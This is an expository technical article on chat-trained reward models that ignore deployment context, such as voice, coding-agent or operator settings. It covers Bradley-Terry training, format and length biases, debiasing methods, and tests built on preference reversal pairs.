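# Reward models that ignore deployment context: scoring voice, agent and operator-configured responses with models trained on chat

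## What a reward model sees when it scores a response

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates how good a language model's response is with a single number. Developers use that number to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, or to pick the best of several responses. Most published reward models learned to score from comparisons of written answers to chat prompts. Language models now also answer telephones, edit code and run inside products that other companies have configured. In these settings, the better of two answers is often not the one a chat reader would choose, so a chat-trained reward model can push the language model towards the worse one.

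The same response can deserve different scores depending on where it is used. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe for four, and the response has a heading, a bulleted list of ingredients with the quantities in bold, and six numbered steps. On a kitchen screen it deserves a high score, because the cook can glance back at a step while working. Over the phone, a speech synthesiser either reads the asterisks aloud or drops them, and the caller hears a run of fragments with no way to scroll back. In a coding tool, where a developer wants a sample recipe in a cooking site's data file, the right response is a change to that file and perhaps a sentence reporting it.

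The facts that separate these cases make up the *deployment context*. They include the output modality (text on a screen, or speech), the task setting (a conversation, or an agent at work on files) and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The *operator*, the business or developer who builds a product on the model, usually writes the system prompt. A reward model is *context-blind* if it ranks two responses the same way even when a change of context changes which one is better. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Many comparisons of answers, perhaps most, are non-basic. For example, the better reply to a medical question may depend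 on whether a doctor asked it.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward model training starts with comparisons, in which an annotator (a person or another model) reads a prompt and two responses and marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and used every pair in each ranking, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. It trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts.

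A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. This layer turns the network's internal state at the final token of the text into one number, the score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Information can therefore affect a particular response's score only if it is in the input text.

The Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers with the annotators' choices. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

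P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Read backwards, the gap is the logarithm of the odds: if annotators choose A over B in 70% of cases, the gap that fits is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small on average over the comparisons:

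loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows with the gap between their scores when the rejected one scores higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward model can therefore lower its score for every answer by the same amount when the prompt mentions a phone call and still be context-blind, because the gap between any two answers stays the same. Tests of a reward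 model should measure that gap.

### What training does with the score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the classic RLHF method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model, called the *policy*, generate responses and adjust it towards the ones that score well. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. In an example about sleep, an early model answers the question in one plain sentence, while a later one uses headings, numbered quick wins and a list of daily habits.

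Left to itself, the last step would chase high scores into strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this step, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses to the same prompt the rescaling cancels, which leaves

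new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β).

When β is small, even a modest gap becomes a very large factor. A real training run stops short of this optimum, so the formula shows which way training pushes the model and how far that push could go.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy without a separate reward model. They rearranged the solution above to replace the score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability, then fit the policy directly to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Errors in the comparisons therefore directly affect the policy. Reward models can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025)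 lists data filtering as another use. A *judge* also evaluates responses, but it is a general language model prompted to score or compare them, whereas a reward model in the narrow sense has learned only to output a score.

Teams can often use an existing reward model instead of training one, but its scores will reflect the comparisons it was trained on. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, uses the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score everything the policy generates, and adds a separate length penalty. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations. The developers also track results on prompts from outside the training set during the run, but these results are also reward-model scores, so they would not expose a fault in the scorer.

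### Three causes of context-blindness

The simplest cause is *missing context*, as when the pipeline gives the reward model the user's prompt and the response but not the system prompt, or when nothing in the text indicates that a synthesiser will speak the response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the annotators' choices but does not reach the reward model. They prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting-theory measure of the average probability that a response beats the alternatives across all the hidden contexts. The count reflects how often people prefer a response but not how much depends on it. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot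 on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

This also happens in real data. In one part of HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that when the two parts are merged, the criterion becomes a hidden context. A developer cannot recover such a context from the labels afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two responses cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. The proof concerns people with different tastes, but a mixture of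 delivery settings creates the same problem. If two thirds of the labels favour bullets, they may come from one audience that mildly prefers bullets or from two audiences that want opposite things.

Giving a reward model the deployment context may not change its scores, because the context can be *inert*, meaning that there is no training pair in which it changes which response is better. Suppose every comparison includes a line indicating whether the answer will be displayed or spoken, and the more accurate answer always wins in both cases. A model that ignores the line fits these data as well as one that uses it. How it treats the line in a harder case then depends on its earlier training, and Pitis and colleagues found that the models they tested do sometimes ignore context they are given. A model learns to use the context from *preference reversal pairs*, each of which combines two responses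 to one prompt with two contexts under which opposite responses are better.

Pitis and colleagues also derive a bound that separates these two faults. The error in a score gap is at most the sum of two terms, one for inferring the wrong context and one for misjudging the responses given the right context. A reward model with missing context must infer it, which can produce the first error. If the context is inert, the model may still make the second error even though the input already contains the relevant facts, so a longer input will not fix the problem.

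The labels themselves may also be wrong, because annotators often judge responses outside the setting where they will be used. They read at their own pace text that a caller will hear once, or rate an agent's closing message without running its code. In the formal model of Pitis and colleagues, an annotator has to infer the user's intent from the prompt before choosing a preferred response. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers were not the people who had written the prompts and might have misread what those people wanted. The prompts came mainly from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and the study used no data from customers' production systems. For a time the labellers also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output, and replaced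 it with narrower ones, such as whether a response would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

Agreement among labellers does not protect against errors that come from labelling responses under the wrong conditions. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. This is good evidence that the scores carry over to new people, but those people were also reading text on a screen, so the test could not detect an error that all readers share. The fix is to collect new labels under the right conditions, which for speech means playing the audio.

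### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, though their direction in chat agrees with what researchers have measured. A company collects comparisons between two versions of the same answers, one with markdown (the asterisks and pound signs that a screen turns into bold type, bullets and headings) and one in plain sentences. Chat supplies 95% of the comparisons, and there annotators prefer markdown 70% of the time. The other 5% come from a voice product, where annotators listen to the answers and prefer the markdown version only 5% of the time. The reward model receives the question and the answer, with no sign of the setting. It can only learn the pooled preference:

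0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.6675.

| Comparisons | Markdown preferred | Score gap for markdown | Effect on the odds of markdown at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 70% | +0.85 | multiplied by about 4,800 |
| Voice alone | 5% | −2.94 | divided by about 6 trillion |
| Pooled | 66.75% | +0.70 | multiplied by about 1,060 |

The pooled gap is slightly too small for chat, which does little harm, but it has the wrong sign for voice. Suppose the policy can detect from its prompt that it is on a phone call, and initially uses markdown in only 1% of spoken answers. If answers with and without markdown otherwise score equally, that share rises to about 91% at the optimum of training with β = 0.1. Training with this reward model therefore undoes the policy's good behaviour, even though the policy had the context. The effect is much smaller with β = 1, where the odds only double and the share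 rises from 1% to 2%. Best-of-n selection can only choose among the policy's samples. With 16 candidates per answer, at least one contains markdown about 15% of the time, so selection could produce markdown in at most about 15% of answers.

The problem would barely show in overall accuracy. The pooled model contradicts the annotators in 95% of voice comparisons, but it agrees with them in 66.75% of all comparisons. That is only four and a half points below the 71.25% for a model that knew the setting and always ranked the locally preferred version first. Collecting more voice data does not fix the problem if the model still lacks the context. Once voice makes up more than about 31% of the comparisons, the pooled model scores the formatted version lower, and chat users, most of whom like the formatting, lose it.

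In this case, the company can fix the problem by adding the setting to the reward model's input, because its comparisons already show that the preference for markdown reverses between chat and voice. This works only because the voice annotators listened to the responses. If they had read transcripts and preferred markdown 60% of the time, the model would have learned to favor markdown in voice responses even with the setting in its input.

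### How much outsiders can know

Outsiders mostly cannot establish whether the reward models inside the large laboratories have these faults. Lambert writes that the leading research is "often hidden within large technology companies". Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. Their hundred indicators cover the instructions that companies give to data workers and the stages and objectives of training, but none is specifically about the reward model, so even a company with a good score might not have disclosed what its reward model receives as input. The index's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI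 and xAI earn no points for basic information about their models.

Some laboratories may well show their reward models the system prompt or have annotators listen to spoken responses. But *PARM* (2026), which trains reward models for multi-stage systems, observes that conventional reward models typically learn from general preference data and are not tailored to the pipeline whose outputs they score. Most of the available measurements come from open reward models, so for private models they are only hypotheses that the owners can test.

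## What chat comparisons teach about format and style

A chat-trained reward model applies the same format and style preferences in every setting. Some of these preferences are mistakes even in chat, while others suit chat readers and become mistakes only when the answers go to a telephone or a terminal. Anyone who can run the model can find out which preferences it has, even without its training data.

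To measure how one feature of an answer affects its reward model score, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the same answer that differ mainly in that feature. Correlating scores with, for example, the number of bullets is a poor way to measure this, because answers with bullets also tend to be longer and may be more thorough.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

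The study covered five features, with 100 queries for each: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). The queries for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous answers. The sycophancy queries each stated an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. The vagueness queries were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

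The language model GPT-4o answered each query and then rewrote its answer twice. The first rewrite added more of the feature, and the second took the feature out again. For length and structure, the instruction for the first rewrite also said to change nothing else. The test compares the two rewrites and discards the original. Rewriting leaves traces of its own, such as smoother wording, and a comparison with the original would count those traces as effects of the feature. (The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, presumably a copying slip, so anyone repeating the test must write that prompt afresh.)

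Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness the judges were the researchers themselves, because the answers called for knowledge of the field, so those labels come from people who knew the hypothesis. Bharadwaj and colleagues then computed two numbers for each feature:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the version with more of the feature the higher score.
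- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the scorer and the human majority choose different versions.

Miscalibration should be zero. Skew should match the rate at which people choose the same version, which may be far from 50%. With 100 pairs, sampling error alone is about 10 points either way for a rate near 50% and about 6 points for a rate near 90%.

### Wrong in chat, or wrong only elsewhere

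Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of the public Skywork comparison data. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed in more than half, which is worse than chance. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the models chose it in 60.1%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The models therefore have these faults even in chat, before anyone uses them to score responses in another setting.

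The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, yet their miscalibration on structure was only about 15%, the lowest of the five, because chat raters like lists too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the models' skew on structure equalled the human skew, so people must also have chosen the structured version in about nine pairs out of ten. A rule that always picked the list would have disagreed with them only about 10% of the time. In chat, leaning the same way as the raters is nearly enough to match their votes, so the low miscalibration is no evidence that the models can tell when a list helps.

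The same preference for formatting, applied to the same answers, can be badly wrong for another audience. The invented listeners in the pooled-preference example prefer the formatted version 5% of the time, so a scorer that picks it 89.5% of the time must disagree with them in at least 84.5% of pairs.

The preference for structure already appears in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.64 under the Bradley-Terry model. Skew measures only which score is higher, so a moderate preference like this can decide almost every test pair when the answers don't otherwise differ. A tester should record the average gap as well as the skew, because the size of the gap affects the policy's training.

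A reward model can also learn a preference that the annotators did not have. In training pairs where only one answer used jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, but in the controlled test people rejected the answer with jargon almost four times out of five. The answers with jargon in the training data probably had other merits, which the reward models partly attributed to the jargon.

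Using a judge instead of a reward model does not avoid the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

### Differences between scorers

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) show in an earlier study, *From Lists to Emojis*, how much these preferences vary between scorers. They collected answers that contained a given pattern, removed the pattern, and counted how often a scorer chose the original. They used 200 pairs for each pattern and took 50% as the unbiased result, reasoning that two answers with the same content should tie. Comparing results with 50% shows whether a scorer has a preference, but not whether readers share it. The last column of the table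 covers affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are five countries", a common form of conversational padding.

| Scorer | How it scores | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | Affirmative opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Judge trained to compare answers | 99.25 | 88.75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Compares two answers directly | 97 | 93.5 | 47.75 |
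| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | FsfairX with further training against other biases | 77.5 | 84 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Combines scores for several qualities | 98 | 50.5 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Policy trained with DPO, used as a scorer | 37.5 | 50 | 21 |

All of these scorers are now old, so the figures are historical. The variation among them still matters to someone choosing a scorer, because a model with no preference about lists may have an extreme one about bold text, as ArmoRM did. Correcting one preference can also worsen another. OffsetBias further trained FsfairX to reduce several known biases, but not format bias, and the model's win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

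Zhang and colleagues also measured how much data it takes to create a formatting preference. They removed every pair containing a given format from a training set, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always beat the plain one. With no added pairs, the reward model chose the list in 51% of tests. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The set held 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

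So few pairs probably had such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, and nothing left in the training set contradicted the label. The same shift would presumably take more pairs in ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose.

### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to train these preferences out, with mixed results. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from real Arena votes. In each pair, the voter had preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. The models agreed with the voters only 32.8% of the time on average, and the newest, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, agreed 22.9% of the time. These figures overstate the everyday error rate because the test contains only votes that went against the usual pattern,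 and some of those were surely careless. Even so, a scorer with no bias toward length or format should agree with the voters at least half the time.

On mathematics problems, reward models can favor concise answers over wordy ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one older reward model and four newer ones, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a wordy correct answer of about 480. The older model picked the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several of the newer models did so less often, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

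One of these overcorrected models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still tended to score longer answers higher on the general benchmark RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score. The direction of a length preference therefore depends on the prompts. A team should run the rewrite test on prompts from its own product, since public chat questions may show the opposite preference.

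Fein and colleagues also found two preferences that can't be detected by counting bullets or words. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Scores also rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. This correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A policy can thus gain or lose reward because of the model family it comes from.

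### How training amplifies a preference

A policy can develop a stronger formatting bias than its reward model shows in tests. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used bold and lists often. For each of about 59,000 prompts, the model wrote five answers, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Every run increased the share of answers with bold and lists, including the run whose reward model had no such formatting in its training data and had scored close to 50% in the paired test. A nearly neutral result on paired rewrites therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy's formatting will stay the same. In free generation, formatted answers may differ from plain ones in other ways that the reward model favors.

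Methods that keep generating new answers during training amplified the preference further. In a second set of runs, which began from a model that used much less formatting, one round of DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for this step, also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this amplification. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.64 that fits the Skywork annotators' choices would multiply the odds of a structured answer by about 600.

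The same happens with length. Liu and colleagues used a reward model from 2024 to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The trained model's average answer grew from 274 words to 331, but a judge's rating of answer quality barely rose, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

### Removing a preference everywhere

The simplest remedy is to delete the training pairs that contain the formatting. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data this way. Win rates for bold and lists fell from about 90% to about 50%, but accuracy on difficult chat comparisons also fell, from 71.4% to 64.4%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports that filtering substantially reduced accuracy. Its win rates for an uncorrected model, 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists, are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so they should not count as an independent replication.

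Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format. The model is trained so that the sum of the two predicts the annotators' choices. An extra loss term pushes the quality score's correlation with the amount of bold text or the number of list items towards zero, and increases the format score's correlation with the same features. Win rates again fell to about 50%, this time with little or no loss of accuracy.

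*Counterfactual data augmentation* repairs an existing reward model by training it further on comparisons in which the answer with the feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the preference label unchanged. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary comparisons mixed in. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

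The gains came mainly from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 points and about 17 points respectively. Miscalibration on structure rose from 12.6% (slightly below the 15% the paper gives elsewhere) to 17.3%. With so few test pairs, the rise could be chance (the 95% interval for the change runs from −5.4 to +14.9 points). But one would expect a rise, because the models' skew on structure had matched the raters' and the new pairs taught the models to mark structure down.

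Other methods edit a finished reward model without retraining it. The last layer computes the score as w · h + b, where h is the network's internal state and w is a list of weights. Liu and colleagues estimate a direction c in which h moves as a feature increases, and subtract part of w along it:

w′ = w − λ × (w · c / c · c) × c.

At λ = 1, movement along c no longer changes the score. Several such edits raised average agreement on the 1,000 Arena pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words after training with the edited reward model, compared with 331 after training with the unedited one.

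The method selects which features to edit using only the answers and their scores, without data on which answers people preferred. It can therefore detect that formatting strongly affects the scores, but not whether the audience wants that effect. The Arena test cannot expose this weakness because the shorter answer is the right choice in every pair.

RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, includes Easy comparisons, where the correct answer has the richer style, and Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer does. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark's makers varied the style by having a language model rewrite detailed markdown answers as detailed plain text and as short plain text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used RM-Bench to test two corrections for length. One is a length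 penalty that subtracts 0.001 points per character, so an answer loses one point for every 1,000 characters. The other is a regression method that estimates how much of the score comes from length and subtracts that amount.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
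| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | Regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

Both corrections raise accuracy on Hard and lower it on Easy. With FsfairX, the regression overcorrects, so the model favours the plainer answer whether or not it is right, and overall accuracy doesn't change. With GRM, the regression leaves the model nearly neutral. Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler method, which fixes fewer than 2% of the network's neurons at their typical values. It mostly avoids the loss on Easy but helps little on Hard, where GRM rises to 47.6% and FsfairX slips to 49.0%.

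### Why one penalty cannot suit both chat and voice

Neutrality towards format would satisfy neither the chat raters, who like lists, nor callers, who cannot use them. The pooled-preference example shows that no other setting of a uniform penalty works either. The pooled scorer there gives markdown a gap of +0.70 in every setting. A penalty p on answers with markdown changes the gap to

0.70 − p,

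again in every setting. Chat needs this gap to be positive, and voice needs it to be negative.

| Penalty | Version that scores higher | Agreement in chat | Agreement in voice | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Markdown | 70% | 5% | 66.75% |
| Above 0.70 | Plain | 30% | 95% | 33.25% |

At a penalty of exactly 0.70, the versions tie and the scorer does no better than chance for either audience. To match the size of the annotators' preference as well as its direction, chat would need a penalty of −0.15, which is a small bonus for markdown, and voice would need 3.64. If the company applied the voice penalty everywhere, the gap for chat would be −2.94 instead of +0.85, and training at a small β would almost eliminate markdown from chat. A team that tuned the penalty for overall accuracy would choose a value below 0.70, possibly zero, and the scorer would still prefer markdown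 in voice responses.

Counterfactual training and last-layer edits have the same limit, because neither adds the deployment context to the reward model's input.

Uniform correction is still the right tool for a preference that no audience shares. A team can identify such preferences by testing the same rewritten pairs on chat readers and on people in the new setting. For a voice product, the second group must hear the answers spoken. If both groups reject the jargon that the reward model scores highly, a uniform correction will help both. If chat readers want lists and callers do not, the team needs a separate correction for each setting, or a reward model trained with the setting in its input.

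## Testing whether a reward model uses its context

Ordinary benchmarks rarely show whether a reward model uses the deployment context it receives, because in most of their comparisons the same response is better whatever the context. A proper test uses preference reversal pairs, in which one response is better in one context and the other is better in a second. A model that ignores context makes the same choice in both, so it must be wrong in one of them.

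### Four scores for each pair

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect the pairs, each with responses A and B and a context that favours each one. Ask people to choose under the conditions that each context describes, and drop the pairs on which they do not make the expected choices.
2. Score A and B in both contexts, using the input template that the reward model will receive in training runs.
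3. Subtract B's score from A's in each context. The ranking flips correctly if this gap is positive where A is better and negative where B is better.
4. Score A and B with no context. This control shows which response the model favours by default.
5. Score them with irrelevant contexts, such as the name of the caller's town, padded to the length of the real ones. The ranking should stay as it was with no context.

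In the following invented example, A is an answer in markdown and B gives the same answer in plain sentences.

| Context in the input | Score of A (markdown) | Score of B (plain) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown on a screen | 2.1 | 1.2 | +0.9 |
| Read aloud by telephone | 1.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |

The telephone context lowers both scores and narrows the gap, but markdown still wins, so the ranking has not flipped. Half the sum of the two gaps, m = 0.7, is the model's standing preference for markdown. Half their difference, d = 0.2, is the effect of the context. The gaps are m + d and m − d, so a correct flip requires

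d > |m|.

Here the context would need more than three times its present effect to flip the preference. Reporting m and d as well as the flips helps distinguish a model that ignores the context (d near zero) from one that uses it too weakly. Weak use is easier to repair. Subtracting 0.7 from the score of every markdown answer would leave gaps of +0.2 on the screen and −0.2 on the telephone, both with the right sign. When d is zero, the two gaps are equal, so no uniform penalty can give them opposite signs.

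### From flips to accuracy

Published tests usually report accuracy, the share of judgements that are right, where a judgement is one pair in one context. Suppose that a share f of the pairs flips correctly and the rest never flip. A pair that flips correctly contributes two right judgements. A pair that never flips contributes one right and one wrong, because the model picks the same response both times. Therefore

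accuracy = f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

A model that ignores the context gets 50%. An accuracy of 75%, which would look respectable on an ordinary benchmark, means that the context did not change the ranking in half the pairs. At 90%, the ranking stayed the same in one pair in five.

Some pairs may flip the wrong way, with B winning where A is better and A winning where B is better. If f is the share of pairs that flip correctly and w is the share that flip the wrong way, accuracy is (1 + f − w)/2. An accuracy of 75% can therefore come from 50% correct flips and no wrong ones, or from 60% correct and 10% wrong. A model whose rankings changed at random would flip as many pairs wrongly as correctly and so score 50%. Wrong-way flips suggest that the ranking changes with any added text, whatever it means, and the irrelevant contexts in step 5 test for this directly.

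With 200 independent judgements, the 95% interval near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 7 points either way. The two judgements on one pair are not independent, because a context-blind model always gets exactly one of them right, so it is safer to count pairs. With 200 pairs, the interval for f is about 7 points either way when f is near 50%, and the interval for accuracy is about half that. Pairs written from the same template, or about the same prompt, add less information than the same number of independent pairs.

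Accuracy should also be reported for each context, because an average across contexts hides the model's default preference. A scorer that always prefers markdown gets every screen judgement right and every telephone judgement wrong. Pitis and colleagues found a milder case when they relabelled a test set to match the preferences of five simulated users. With no information about the user, their own reward model matched 78.0% of one user's choices and 31.3% of another's, and its average over all five was 52.8%, close to chance.

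The no-context control also shows whether the comparisons need the context at all. Preference Bench is a set of 1,998 comparisons written by GPT-4, each with a scoring criterion as context. UltraRM, an open reward model, picked the right response in 88.8% of the comparisons without seeing the criterion and in 91.0% with it. High accuracy on such a set is therefore almost no evidence that a model uses context.

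### Off-the-shelf scorers on reversal pairs

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets to remove that shortcut. They began with about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, keeping only those without a single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria that reasonable people might hold and two good responses, each better under a different criterion. The criteria could not be direct opposites. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each item against the requirements and was told to reject doubtful ones.

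One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response uses verified nutritional facts and historical data under one criterion, and considers the economic impact on the food industry under the other. A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a *scenario* describing the user's situation. In the pizza example, one student is writing for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business competition.

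The test set has 1,000 pairs, and none of their prompts appear in the training set of 10,167 pairs. In a check of 100 samples, people made the intended choice 97% of the time when given criteria and 95% of the time when given scenarios. The contexts therefore contain enough information for a person to choose correctly.

The table gives accuracy for scorers not trained on RPR, all from 2024 or earlier. The last two columns convert accuracy into net flips (f − w), the share of pairs that flipped correctly minus the share that flipped the wrong way.

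| Scorer | How it scores | No context (%) | Criteria (%) | Scenarios (%) | Net flips, criteria (%) | Net flips, scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | Reward model | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 | 75 | 55 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | Reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 73 | 50 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | Judge trained to apply stated criteria | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | Judge | 49.4 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 70 | 49 |
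| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | Judge | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 85 | 62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 80 | 50 |

The no-context figures are not exactly 50%, which suggests that the published test judged each pair in only one of its two contexts. The net flips are therefore estimates with a sampling error of roughly 3 to 6 points.

Both reward models were trained on general comparisons, but a stated criterion still changed their ranking correctly in about three quarters of the pairs, so "context-blind" may be too strong a term for them. They did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo on scenarios. Among the judges, instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, mattered more than size. The 70B version of Llama 3 without this tuning scored 72.6% on criteria, well below the tuned 8B version.

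Every scorer did worse on scenarios than on criteria, by about 10 to 15 points for those in the table. A criterion names the feature the response should have, while a scenario leaves the scorer to infer it. Most deployment contexts resemble scenarios. For example, "A synthesiser will read this answer to a caller" does not mention bullets, so the scorer has to infer that they are unwelcome. A team can locate the fault by writing each context both ways. If the ranking flips when the input includes "avoid lists and symbols" but not when it only mentions the telephone, the model has failed to infer what the telephone implies.

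RPR is probably also easier than a deployment test because a scorer could choose correctly on some items by matching words. In the pizza example, the response that suits the nutrition criterion contains the phrase "From a nutritional standpoint", and the other contains a promise to examine economic benefits. Matching words would not help with a note about speech synthesis, which shares no words with the plain sentences that suit it. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their efforts to avoid ambiguous items made preferences "rather 'easy'" to judge once the context is known.

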